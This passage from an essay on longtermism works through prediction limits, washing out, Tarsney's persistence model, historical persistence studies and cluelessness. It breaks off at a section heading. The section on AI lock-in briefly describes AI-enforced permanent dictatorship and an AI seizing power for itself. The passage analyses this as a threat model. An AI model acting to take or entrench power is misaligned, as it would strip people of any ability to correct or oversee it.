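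Outside an experiment, researchers can observe only one course of events. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. They had extensive data on the users, the content and how earlier posts had done, but their best models explained less than half of the variation. This doesn't prove that the rest was luck, because a better model might explain more. They therefore also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network. In the simulation, accurate prediction was possible in principle, but even slight uncertainty about a post's quality made predictions much less accurate. These results apply to real posts only to the extent that the simulation resembles Twitter.

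Salganik later helped run a larger test, the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The organisers had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around 2000 and had recorded nearly 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. They gave 160 teams these data, along with some of the families' outcomes when the child was 15, and asked them to predict the rest. The six outcomes included school grades, eviction and material hardship.

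The scores were R² values, which measure improvement over predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) investigated the failure in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They interviewed 40 of the families and divided the prediction error into two parts:

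average squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

*Irreducible error* comes from differences between children with identical records, since even the best model must predict the same result for all of them. *Learning error* is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average for children with those records. It shrinks as the model is trained on data from more families.

Error called "irreducible" is irreducible only for a given set of records. Some of it comes from missing data. A survey question about grandparents helping with homework might have distinguished two children whose records were identical. But no survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded an accident at age 12. The low scores show how little could be predicted about each child from those records, but they don't show how much of the error came from luck.

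### When a single death changes a country

Whether accidents can redirect whole countries matters more for the distant future than whether they can affect songs, posts or children's grades. On 8 November 1939, Adolf Hitler was giving a speech in a Munich beer hall and planned to fly back to Berlin. Fog made flying unsafe, so he left early to catch a train. Thirteen minutes later, a bomb hidden near the speaker's platform exploded and killed eight people. If the sky had been clear, he would probably have died ten weeks into the Second World War. But we can't replay the war without him, so we can't learn from this case alone how much his death would have changed.

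*Hit or Miss* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares countries whose leaders died in assassination attempts between 1875 and 2004 with countries whose leaders survived them. Once an assassin has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies depends largely on chance, so this comparison works much like a randomised trial. A comparison with peaceful countries would be misleading, because countries where someone tries to kill the leader are unusual.

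Countries whose autocrat died were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year, and on average the change lasted. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts. Jones and Olken conclude that small sources of randomness can have a pronounced effect on history.

If no death ever prevented a move towards democracy, the 13-point difference also suggests that in about 87 of every 100 cases, the country's direction that year would have been the same whether or not the leader was killed. Most attempts fail, so the estimate is based on a limited number of deaths. It also can't separate the effect of killing an autocrat from the effect of a failed attempt. A leader who survives may become more repressive, which would widen the gap between successful and failed attempts even if the deaths changed little.

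### What stays predictable

Lorenz pointed out that the details of turbulent flow are irregular, but its statistics are often regular. His doubling rule is an example. Someone who knows the starting number to three decimal places can't predict the fiftieth number, but for almost every starting number, the long-run average is one half, and the average of the next thousand numbers will usually be within 0.02 of that.

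Climate scientists rely on the same distinction. They can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on 7 January 2060, but they can be confident that Paris will be colder that January than in July. They can also estimate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet. Sunlight and greenhouse gases set the average conditions, and small differences in the starting state affect the weather on a particular day.

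Much of the evidence that societies are unpredictable concerns individual songs or people, so it is weak evidence about how predictable averages are. In the Fragile Families Challenge, predictions of children's grades with an R² of 0.2 had a typical error of about 0.9 standard deviations for one child. For the average grade of 1,000 children, the error would be only about 0.03 standard deviations if the individual errors were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because a recession or a change in grading could affect all the children at once.

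Societies also have feedback that limits the effect of accidents. When a shop closes, its customers go to another, and a rival often opens nearby. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay that set out the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had not yet published. If Darwin had died on his voyage around the world two decades earlier, biologists would probably still have learned of the theory within a few years of when they did. Economic growth also tends to return to its average after an unusual year. Lunsford and West's median estimate implies that only about 1% of the departure is left after three years. But a return to normal growth doesn't by itself recover the output lost in a recession.

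Feedback can amplify a disturbance instead of restoring the earlier course. In a bank run, each withdrawal gives other customers a reason to withdraw their money, so a rumour can destroy a sound bank. Averages are also less useful for prediction when a country's course depends on one person's decisions or survival. Whether everyday accidents change the large-scale course of history therefore depends on institutions, especially on how much power they give to one person.

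### A different future may not be a better or worse one

Suppose we want the fiftieth number in Lorenz's sequence to be as high as possible, and we can add a millionth to today's number. After about 20 steps, the effect of this nudge is as large as the whole range, so the fiftieth number will probably be very different from what it would have been. But if we know today's number only to three decimal places, every value of the fiftieth number is about equally likely with or without the nudge, so its expected value is one half either way. In the notation of the previous section, Y₁ − Y₀ is probably large, but its expected value is practically zero.

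People's actions may affect the distant future in a similar way. If you stop a stranger to ask for directions, they may catch a later bus, meet someone else on it and have different children. Everyone descended from those children will exist partly because of your question. This is a good reason to think that almost any act changes who lives in the distant future and what happens to them, but we can't infer from it whether asking for directions makes the future better or worse.

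Other actions do push in a known direction. Because weather is sensitive to small changes, burning a tonne of coal changes which storms occur decades from now, and nobody can say whether the new storms will hit more people than the ones they replace. Burning the coal also warms the planet slightly, which we know from the physics of greenhouse gases. In the assassinations that Jones and Olken studied, the deaths of autocrats made moves towards democracy more likely on average, an effect they could detect only because they had many similar cases to compare.

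We can't determine from sensitive dependence alone whether an action's distant effects lean towards good, towards bad, or neither. Whether the effects of unknown direction cancel out in the action's expected value depends on how we should assign probabilities, and we can't settle that with Lorenz's equations or the social experiments.

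## Whether an effect lasts or fades

Asking a stranger for directions may change who is alive in the year 2400, but we have no reason to expect it to make that year better or worse. Even when an action clearly does good today, its expected effect may shrink to nothing over time, which philosophers call *washing out*. Greaves and MacAskill describe the objection to longtermism that follows from this. If the expected differences between our options fade fast enough, the best option will usually depend on near-term effects, however many people live later.

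Investment as a share of GDP, for example, returns to its average slowly. On Lunsford and West's median estimate, about 96% of a departure from the average carries over from one year to the next. If a tax break raises the share by one percentage point and then expires, the expected increase falls to a sixtieth of a point after 100 years and about a billionth of a point after 500.

The tax break will still have changed who works where and who marries whom, so the world of 2500 may be very different because of it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore reject the claim that actual effects wash out, but they find it much more plausible that expected effects do, and only expected effects can guide a choice.

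### States that last

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some decisions fade, but deny that all do. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. While the ball is on the grass, the wind rolls it back and forth, and a small push soon stops mattering. If the ball falls into a hole, it stays there. Someone who nudges the ball when it is near a hole can therefore affect where it will be for a very long time without forecasting the wind.

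Greaves and MacAskill call a state of the world *persistent* if we should expect it to last an extremely long time once the world is in it. An action's effects won't quickly fade if the world might soon settle into one of several persistent states, some are much better than others, and the action changes their relative probabilities.

Human extinction is the clearest example of a lasting effect, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time. Survival is also persistent, though less so. A donor who helps prevent extinction this century doesn't need to know what people will be doing in the year 10,000, only that there would be no people if humanity had died out. *Lock-in*, a state of the world that is very unlikely to end once it begins, could have similarly lasting effects without anyone dying. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism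 Forum, notes that the world could enter some of these states in the near future, so a longtermist can care about distant effects without forecasting distant events.

This is a good reply to the objection that longtermists must predict the year 10,000, but the donor still has other predictions to make, and some have much better evidence behind them than others. Forecasters have shown skill at predicting some rare political events up to 25 years ahead, so people may be able to judge whether a dangerous event could happen soon. The donor must also predict whether a grant will change the odds, and experienced forecasters struggled to beat simple rules on impact forecasts of this kind five to ten years ahead. Nobody has ever scored a forecast that a state of the world would last for thousands of years.

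Greaves and MacAskill add that a donor who finds no good option today could pay for research into finding one, or save the money until one appears. Washing out would defeat longtermism only if every option had a negligible expected effect and we could be nearly certain that nobody would discover a better one. But the saved money would also have to last. Greaves and MacAskill mention the yearly risk that a future government will misuse it, though they expect legal protections to reduce that risk and investment returns to outweigh it.

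### How rarely something must undo the effect

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), worked out how long a difference has to last for a longtermist to be right. He considers *persistent-difference strategies*, which try to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there when it would otherwise have stayed out. Their value depends on four factors:

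- *Importance* is how much better the target state is than its absence.
- *Tractability* is how much the action raises the probability of the target state.
- *Persistence* is how long the target state lasts once the world is in it.
- *Complement persistence* is how long its absence would have lasted.

People easily forget complement persistence, which is how long the old state of affairs would have lasted without the action. If a campaign wins a law that parliament would have passed ten years later anyway, the campaign adds only ten years of the law, even if the law stands for a thousand years.

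Tarsney combines persistence and complement persistence into a single number, the rate of *exogenous nullifying events*. These events put the world into or out of the target state regardless of what the donor did. They are "exogenous" because they are equally likely whichever option the donor chooses. If the target is that an intelligent civilisation exists, a war that destroys civilisation is one such event, and so is the evolution of a new intelligent species after humanity has died out. Once either happens, the donor's earlier choice no longer affects whether the world is in the target state.

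His example is a philanthropist with $1 million. Spent on public health in poor countries, it would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, which Tarsney treats as one unit of value. The alternative is research on preventing human extinction, and he counts its benefits only from about the year 3000. He chose most of his figures to make things hard for longtermism:

1. If humanity spent all its working time for the next thousand years on surviving until then, he assumes, it could raise the chance by at least one percentage point.
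2. $1 million buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total. Its share of that percentage point is *p* = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
3. Civilisation on Earth produces about 6 billion years of healthy life every year, which makes *v* = 600,000 units a year.

If nullifying events happen at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the research is the yearly gain, *pv*, multiplied by that chance and added up over all future years:

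value = pv ∫ e^(−rt) dt = pv / r = (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) / r.

We divide by *r* because 1/*r* is the average wait for the first event. If such events happen once every thousand years on average, a difference lasts a thousand years on average.

The research is worth more than the health programme if its value exceeds one unit. This requires *r* to be below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or fewer than one nullifying event every 83 million years on average. Tarsney also stops counting value after 500 million years, when the Sun's heat may make the Earth uninhabitable. This cutoff barely changes the threshold, but it limits the research's value to 6 units even if no nullifying event occurs.

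He calls this threshold extremely demanding. The annual chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it on its own. The estimates of near-term extinction risk that he cites generally imply at least 10⁻⁴ a year, about 8,000 times the threshold. The most pessimistic, a 50% chance of extinction within a century, implies about 7 × 10⁻³ a year.

### What changes if people settle other stars

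The calculation so far assumes that every future year has the same value. In Tarsney's second model, people leave Earth around the year 3000 and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. He assumes that the average star supports 300 million people, or 30,000 units a year. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so they have settled about 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ × t³ stars after *t* years.

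For as long as they remain within the Milky Way, we can work out the value by hand. The sum of t³e^(−rt) over all future years is 6/r⁴, so

value ≈ (2 × 10⁻¹⁴) × 30,000 × (9.2 × 10⁻⁸) × 6 / r⁴ ≈ (3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶) / r⁴.

This equals one unit when *r* is about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. The break-even rate is therefore about 11,000 times higher than if people stay on Earth. The table gives the value of the research in both models, and values above 1 favour it over the health programme.

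| Nullifying events per year | Staying on Earth | Settling other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Because of the fourth power, small disagreements about *r* lead to large differences in the value of the research. It is worth 3.3 units at a risk of about 1% a century (10⁻⁴ a year), but only 0.2 at 2% a century. The value grows more slowly as *r* falls below 10⁻⁵ because the settlers reach the edge of the galaxy after about 1.3 million years, and stars are much scarcer beyond it.

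Even when the research is the better option, this need not be because of events billions of years away. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, 99% of its value comes within about a million years. Tarsney therefore suggests that longtermists may have reason to care about the next few thousand or million years, but much less reason to care about the billions after that.

### Better odds and tiny probabilities

Tarsney's value for *p* is a deliberate underestimate. He cites another estimate, that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point, which implies a *p* of at least 10⁻⁷ for $1 million, five million times his value. Using this higher value in the formula for a civilisation that stays on Earth raises the threshold to 0.06 nullifying events a year, which is above the most pessimistic estimate of extinction risk. Tarsney's own optimistic example, with *p* at 10⁻¹⁰ and a civilisation a hundred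 times as valuable as today's, gives a threshold of 0.006.

The settlement threshold changes much less because it depends on the fourth root of *p*, so making *p* 10,000 times larger raises it only about tenfold. If people stay on Earth, then, the case for the research depends as much on what $1 million can achieve as on how long the achievement lasts. All these figures also depend on *p* being positive, which is a separate question.

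In any case, Tarsney thinks it would be a mistake to choose one best guess for *r*. Suppose we think the yearly rate of nullifying events is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The average rate is about 1 in 200, and at that rate a difference has practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years. But if the rate is 1 in a million, the difference has a 99% chance of lasting that long, so its overall chance is about 50%. Over long periods, the overall chance depends mostly on the most stable possibilities, even if they are unlikely.

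Tarsney then asks how little confidence in the favourable possibilities is enough. If we give a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle other stars, and a further 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is then no more than 10⁻⁶, the research is worth at least 47 units. He also considers faster travel and civilisations that capture most of a star's energy to run vast numbers of happy digital minds. If we give faster travel a 1 in 100 chance and such civilisations a one in a million chance, the research is worth more than 100 billion units.

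Tarsney is uneasy about this result. Almost all of the 47 units come from an outcome with a probability of about 2 in 10²⁰, which is a one in a million chance of a very stable, star-settling civilisation multiplied by a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance that the grant made the difference. Many people think that expected value is a poor guide when the result depends on such a small chance of a huge benefit, a worry philosophers call *fanaticism*. One of the paper's reviewers might have given the fast travel and the digital minds a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove them from the calculation. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, but admits that the evidence doesn't settle it.

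The seriousness of the worry again depends on the inputs. Someone who puts *p* at 10⁻⁷ and thinks settlement and great stability are more likely than not might have to ignore every outcome less likely than 10⁻⁸ to prefer the health programme. That probability is close to the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth this century, which governments pay to guard against. Tarsney concludes that the difficulty of predicting distant effects is a serious problem for longtermism but not a fatal one.

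Tarsney infers from his models that preventing extinction may be worth more than improving institutions or values, because nullifying events are probably much more common for reforms than for extinction. A reformed institution may relapse, and if reformers fail now, others may succeed in fifty years. But he also sees a weakness in the case for preventing extinction. A civilisation could survive for millions of years while drifting between good and bad governments, so its goodness would not last. He doubts that the good and bad periods would balance closely enough to bring the expected value of its survival near zero.

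### Why a constant risk limits the value of survival

Tarsney sets *p* and *r* separately, but when the danger is extinction they may be linked. Suppose that the risk of extinction is *c* in every century, forever, and that a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. It then raises the chance of survival by *fc*. Humanity can expect to last about 1/*c* centuries after that, each worth *V*, so the project's value is

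fc × V / c = fV.

A higher risk gives us more to prevent, but it also shortens the future survivors can expect, and these two effects cancel. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only one century of civilisation, however high the risk is. At Tarsney's yearly figure, that is 600 billion years of healthy life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad presents much the same problem as a dilemma for people who want to prevent catastrophes. If risks are high, another catastrophe will probably happen instead of the one they prevent, and if risks are low, it will be hard to find a catastrophe to prevent.

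The dilemma can be avoided if the risk falls over time. If it is 1% this century and one in a million in every later century, removing this century's risk is worth about 10,000 centuries of civilisation. Many longtermists believe that we live in an unusually dangerous period like this. Tarsney finds the idea plausible but speculative. Settling space would protect people from asteroids, but much less from engineered diseases or hostile AI, and a hundred years ago hardly anyone could have imagined the dangers that most worry people today. On the other hand, if humanity survives another thousand years, that will be some evidence that the dangers are not extreme. Space settlement would also weaken the dilemma by making later centuries worth far more than this one.

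### What history shows about lasting effects

Nobody can measure the future rate of nullifying events, but economists have studied whether events from centuries ago still have effects. Nathan Nunn found that the African countries that lost the most people to the slave trades are poorer today. With Leonard Wantchekon, he found that people from the ethnic groups that slavers raided most heavily are less trusting. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish colonial government forced villages within a certain area of Peru and Bolivia to send men to work in the mines. Melissa Dell compared places on either side of the area's old boundary and found that households inside it still consumed about a quarter less than those outside.

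Morgan Kelly argued in 2019 that many results like these could be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, soil and religion, so 400 districts may provide no more evidence than 20 unrelated ones. In 27 such studies, Kelly replaced the historical cause with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map, and these often fitted the present-day data better than the real history did.

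The best support for a claim that an effect has lasted is evidence that an accident of geography would be unlikely to produce. Slavers mostly worked from the coast, and Nunn and Wantchekon found that Africans who live nearer the coast are less trusting, while people outside Africa show no such pattern. But when Kelly later allowed for broad geographic trends in 25 studies, the effects typically shrank by more than half. Some lasting effects are probably real, but the published estimates are likely to be too large on average.

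Even if all of these effects were real, they would help little in estimating the rates on which Tarsney's comparison depends. At a rate of 10⁻⁴ a year, about 96% of differences would last 400 years, and at 10⁻⁵ more than 99% would. Economists would need many well-measured cases to tell these rates apart, yet in the settlement model the research is worth 10,000 times as much at the lower rate.

Hardly anyone intended or foresaw these lasting effects. Slave traders wanted money and did not set out to make villages distrustful in the twenty-first century, and the Spanish crown wanted silver. Tarsney mentions the founders of family fortunes as a possible exception, since they may predict better than chance how their heirs will live. But he finds more failures than successes in the history of thinking about the distant future. Longtermists need effects that last and that someone can predict, and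 most persistence studies only look for effects that last.

Thorstad concludes more pessimistically from the same research that lasting effects are rare even where we would expect them. Half a century after American bombing, the most heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam did not differ detectably from other areas in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Like a trial, this kind of comparison can miss effects shared by all the groups compared, so comparing a country's districts would not reveal that a war had impoverished the whole country. Thorstad grants that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have mattered in other ways, since it ended a major war.

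He also notes that in most of the cases where effects lasted, the short-term effects were comparably important. The slave trade killed and enslaved millions of people, so nobody needed to consider the distant future to see that it was terrible.

### How quickly large effects become unlikely

Thorstad's broader argument is that any action might have an enormous effect on the distant future, but this possibility matters little if the probability falls quickly enough as the effect gets larger. He calls this *rapid diminution*. If an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, for example, the chance of saving more than 50 lives is less than one in a million, and astronomical effects add practically nothing to the expected value.

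How much the largest possible effects matter depends on how quickly effects become less likely as they get larger. If an effect ten times as large is always a hundred times less likely, each tenfold increase in size adds a tenth as much expected value as the one before, and we can ignore the largest effects. If it is only five times less likely, each increase adds twice as much as the one before, and the largest effects we can imagine account for most of the expected value. The bombing studies suggest that most actions are like the first case, but we can't tell from a few dozen historical cases how likely the very largest effects are.

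Thorstad accepts that some actions have a real chance of greatly changing the distant future, but he adds that the good and bad possibilities often cancel. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed Western history, and it is still very hard to say whether the change was for the better. If we start with no idea whether an action's distant effects are good or bad, weak evidence should move us only slightly. Under the formula used earlier for noisy predictions, if a prediction's error is 100 times the spread of effects we thought plausible, we should shrink the predicted effect to about a ten-thousandth of its size.

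A third problem is that people may never think of the best long-term options. For example, treating 17 particular children for blindness on particular days might greatly improve history, but no donor could find those children.

Thorstad allows that asteroid detection may escape all three problems, because extinction is permanent, astronomers have good evidence about impacts, and Congress already had a workable programme to fund. He thinks the problems are harder to escape for engineered pandemics and hostile AI, where there is less evidence and forecasting is more difficult. He concludes that longtermism may be true of some decisions but probably not of most. This is compatible with Greaves and MacAskill's reply, which needs only some good options. They and Thorstad disagree about how many there are.

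### Schwitzgebel's argument about the next billion years

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives three arguments that we can't justifiably believe anything we can do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now.

Schwitzgebel's first argument is that an action has some chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects that nobody can predict. If we count all of them, the expected value includes an infinite gain and an infinite loss, which have no definite sum, and adding a finite benefit such as saving a million lives makes no difference. This would also defeat the case for malaria nets, because giving someone a net has some chance of infinite effects too. Schwitzgebel concludes that we must stop counting effects at some point. But a longtermist could agree and still count effects for the next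 ten million years.

The second is that we can't tell which actions are more likely to have good effects that far ahead. In the 2025 draft of the paper, Schwitzgebel applies this even to nuclear war and human extinction. This argument is about whether an effect is good or bad, not how long it lasts.

The third is that even if an action were more likely to do good than harm, its chance of doing so after a billion years would be negligible, because probabilities compound. For example, a difference with a 99% chance of surviving each century has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of lasting a million. Its chance of lasting a billion years is a decimal point followed by more than 43,000 zeros. Multiplied by that probability, even the value of a civilisation that filled the galaxy would be negligible.

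Schwitzgebel himself suggests a risk of this size. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a blog post that disputes his view, quotes him as saying that future generations may face an existential risk of "perhaps 1/100 per century or more". He is right that humanity could not survive a million years at that rate. But 1% a century is about 10⁻⁴ a year, and with that risk the research is still worth 3.3 times as much as the health programme in Tarsney's settlement model. Almost all of the value arrives within about 100,000 years, so longtermism can be true even if the next billion years are irrelevant.

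Compounding also matters much less if we are unsure how large the risk is. If we give a 1% chance that civilisation eventually becomes so stable that a difference would almost certainly last a billion years, then the difference has about a 1% chance overall of lasting that long, however quickly it would fade in the other cases. Schwitzgebel could call that chance negligible only if he were nearly certain that civilisation will never become that stable, and the evidence can hardly support such confidence either way.

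In *Don't Make Moral Calculations Based on the Far Future*, a version of his argument for the magazine The Latecomer, Schwitzgebel allows guesses about the total good or bad effects of our actions over the next hundred years, and "maybe the thousand-year future". His dispute with Tarsney is therefore mainly about the period between a thousand and a million years from now. Schwitzgebel also accepts much of the practical advice of Toby Ord, a longtermist philosopher who wants humanity to take existential risks more seriously, but he objects to justifying that caution by what might happen in a million years.

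### Whether AI could make a state of the world permanent

Dictatorships have ended because rulers died, because soldiers or officials refused to obey, and because rivals at home or abroad defeated them. Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI far more capable than humans could remove these threats. The first country to build such a system might use it to dominate the world. AI police could stop rebellions, and an AI army would not stage a coup. The ruler could give the system his goals and hand it power before he died. The system would not age, because software can be copied indefinitely. An AI that took power for itself could last for the same reasons. In either case, the AI's goals would largely determine how good the future was.

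In 2025 MacAskill argued that advanced technology might also make other arrangements permanent, for example if people settled space or no longer died. If any of this became possible, the past would be a poor guide, since the forces that have undone every earlier empire might stop working. That is a reason not to treat the bombing studies as evidence against lock-in by AI, but it also means that no historical record supports the claim that such a state would last.

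Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical review of MacAskill's book, quotes a paper's claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The review objects that this assumes something close to world peace. Greaves and MacAskill's route through conquest avoids that assumption, but it requires one country to gain a large enough lead that nobody can stop it.

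The value of preventing a permanent dictatorship also depends on complement persistence, which here means how long the world would then stay free of one. If another dictatorship had a 1% chance of locking itself in during each later century, preventing the first would gain about 100 centuries of freedom on average, not millions of years. To gain more, people would also have to make later dictatorships much less likely, perhaps by building institutions that could resist them for as long as the first would have lasted.

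## Whether the sign of a distant effect can be known

A lasting effect is worth causing only if it is good. When Tarsney compared a health programme with $1 million of research on preventing extinction, his results depended on *p*, the amount by which the research raises the chance that a civilisation exists in a thousand years. He points out that *p* could be negative, since it is a difference between two probabilities, but he takes it to be positive because nobody would choose the research as a way to protect civilisation unless they thought it would help. He also assumes that harmful side effects are not the main disagreement between longtermists and their critics.

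These assumptions suit a study of how long effects last, but the longer an effect lasts, the more its sign matters. In Tarsney's model in which people settle other stars, if an event that undoes the difference happens once every 100,000 years on average, the research is worth 33,200 times as much as the health programme. If the research instead lowered the chance of survival by the same amount, it would do 33,200 times as much harm as the programme does good. A donor who thinks these are the only two possibilities should prefer the research if they are more than 50.0015% sure that it helps. If they are less than 49.9985% sure, the research's expected net harm is larger than the programme's benefit. Very slight evidence about the sign, if anyone has it, would therefore settle the choice.

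### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could combine the findings on forecasting with the size of the future:

1. People's skill at forecasting falls to nothing within decades.
2. Most of the value that an action affects lies further ahead than that.
3. Nothing else tells us whether an action's distant effects lean towards good or bad.
4. Therefore we can't say whether any action is good on balance.

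This conclusion covers every action, including doing nothing. It gives no reason to buy malaria nets instead of funding research on extinction, because nets have distant effects too.

The claim about forecasting is too strong. Tetlock's nuclear specialists had considerable skill 25 years ahead, and astronomers can predict eclipses a thousand years ahead. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that nobody has shown they can predict the effects of an action more than a couple of decades ahead. That may be enough for the sceptic, but it is a gap in the evidence, since nobody has tested such predictions and found that they fail.

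The claim that most of the value lies further ahead could be about what will actually happen or about expected value. The first claim is almost certainly true, because even asking a stranger for directions can change who is born later. This counts against the philosopher G. E. Moore's suggestion in 1903 that the effects of an action become trivial after enough time, and against J. J. C. Smart's later comparison of them to fading ripples on a pond.

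Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, also rejects the idea that all these effects will cancel out. If an action has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total will typically be about 80 away from zero. With a million effects, it will be about 800 away. The total shrinks relative to the number of effects but grows in absolute size, and it soon exceeds the value of one small good deed.

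Distant effects may not dominate the expected value of our actions, because expected effects may wash out, shrinking toward zero over time. Washing out and cluelessness are rival objections to longtermism. Someone who is sure that expected effects wash out can often tell from an action's near effects whether it is good, so anyone who thinks we can never tell must believe that distant effects still matter a great deal.

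### Why noise alone is not enough

Suppose an action does 1 unit of good now and also has an unpredictable distant effect with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The chance that the total is good is only about 50.4%, but the expected total is still +1, the same as without the distant effect. Someone who took 40,000 independent actions like this one would have about a 98% chance of doing good overall, because the distant effects would mostly cancel out while the small benefits added up.

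Now suppose that we don't know the average of the distant effect, except that it lies somewhere between −2 and +2:

| Average distant effect | Expected total | Chance that the total is good |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 49.6% |
| −1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0 | +1 | 50.4% |
| +2 | +3 | 51.2% |

The chance of a good total hardly changes, but the expected total ranges from −1 to +3, so we can't tell whether to take the action. The sceptic therefore has to show that we can't estimate the expected total even roughly, not only that the distant future is unpredictable.

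Observation won't settle this. Estimating the average effect with a standard error of 0.5 would require the outcomes of about 40,000 independent actions of this kind. Medical researchers can collect similar data on aspirin because they learn within weeks whether patients survive, but nobody has a single completed case for effects a thousand years away.

### How a weak estimate can change sign

Without such cases, a donor has to combine a rough estimate of the distant effect with whatever they believed beforehand. The formula for discounting noisy predictions assumes that the donor started out expecting an effect of zero. If they expected an effect of *m*, with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate is *e*, with a standard error of σ, the best combined estimate is

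(m/τ² + e/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²).

Suppose the donor starts out slightly pessimistic, with *m* = −0.1 and τ = 1, and a researcher estimates that a project has an effect of +5. If the estimate's standard error is 1, the combined figure is about +2.45. If the standard error is 10, it is about −0.05. The combined figure becomes negative when the standard error passes about 7, although the estimate is still +5. For a donor who started at exactly zero, the combined figure would shrink from 2.5 to about 0.05 but never become negative.

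Rethink Priorities modelled how much weight to give to predictions about the distant future, using a starting expectation of zero. It extrapolated the growth in prediction error it had measured over 20 years, and found that a predicted effect eventually shrinks to a tenth of its stated size. The post gives the time this takes as 561 years in one place and 1,600 in another. The model shows how much a prediction should shrink, but because it starts from zero, it can't show whether the prediction should change sign.

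Few people would notice the difference between expecting −0.1 and expecting +0.1. One donor might start at −0.1 because they think people who interfere with things they don't understand usually do slight harm. Another might start at +0.1 because they think well-meant projects usually help a little. Given the same estimate with a standard error of 10, the first would end up at −0.05 and the second at +0.15. The noisier the prediction, the more the sign of the conclusion depends on the starting belief, and there are no past cases to show whose belief was better.

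A figure of −0.05 would hardly matter for an action that also does 1 unit of good today, but it matters for projects that have little purpose apart from their distant effects. Much of what longtermists recommend is of this kind.

### No reasons either way, or reasons on both sides

The sceptic's claim that we can't tell whether an action's distant effects will be good or bad could mean that we have no reason to expect either, or that we have reasons on both sides and can't weigh them. Greaves thinks only the second is a real problem.

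In an influential 2000 paper on the first kind of ignorance, the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are clueless about most of the results of our actions, which is awkward for any theory that judges actions by their results. The usual reply uses expected value. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her. Since the two possibilities are equally plausible, we should give them equal probabilities, and their contributions to the expected value cancel.

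Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Applying the principle everywhere leads to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know only that each book's cover has a single colour. If we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half. If we divide them into ten colours, including red, it is a tenth.

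Greaves accepts that the general principle of indifference fails but thinks that some restricted version must be right. If we know only that someone will toss a coin with two different sides, any probability other than a half seems arbitrary. Medical statisticians often start from a similar assumption before they look at the data from a trial. The two stories about the dictator match in every detail, so she thinks indifference is plainly reasonable here. She calls such cases *simple cluelessness*, and in them we can still judge an action by its foreseeable effects.

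We face *complex cluelessness* about two actions when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one tend to be much better than those of the other, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators count the deaths that the nets prevent, but saving children also changes the size of the population. The children may grow up to have children of their own, and parents may have fewer babies when more of their children survive. A larger population might speed up economic growth or strain natural resources. Greaves also raises a worry from Emily Clough that governments may provide less health care when foreigners pay for it, and citizens may stop demanding it.

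The case that the world has too many people rests on different evidence from the case that it has too few, so we can't give them equal weight just because we are undecided. In the earlier example, the distant effect averages 0 under simple cluelessness and somewhere between −2 and +2 under complex cluelessness.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. One reason to doubt a sharp line is that a simple case can become complex if we think about it longer. Someone who stops to help at a crossing might make passers-by a little kinder or drivers a little more impatient. These mechanisms have no exact counterparts, and each might have large effects over a thousand years. Symmetry may still be a good approximation, but that may not be enough when the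 stakes are enormous. In the earlier example, the average only has to move from 0 to −1, a hundredth of the standard deviation, to cancel the near-term benefit.

### Whether we need one number

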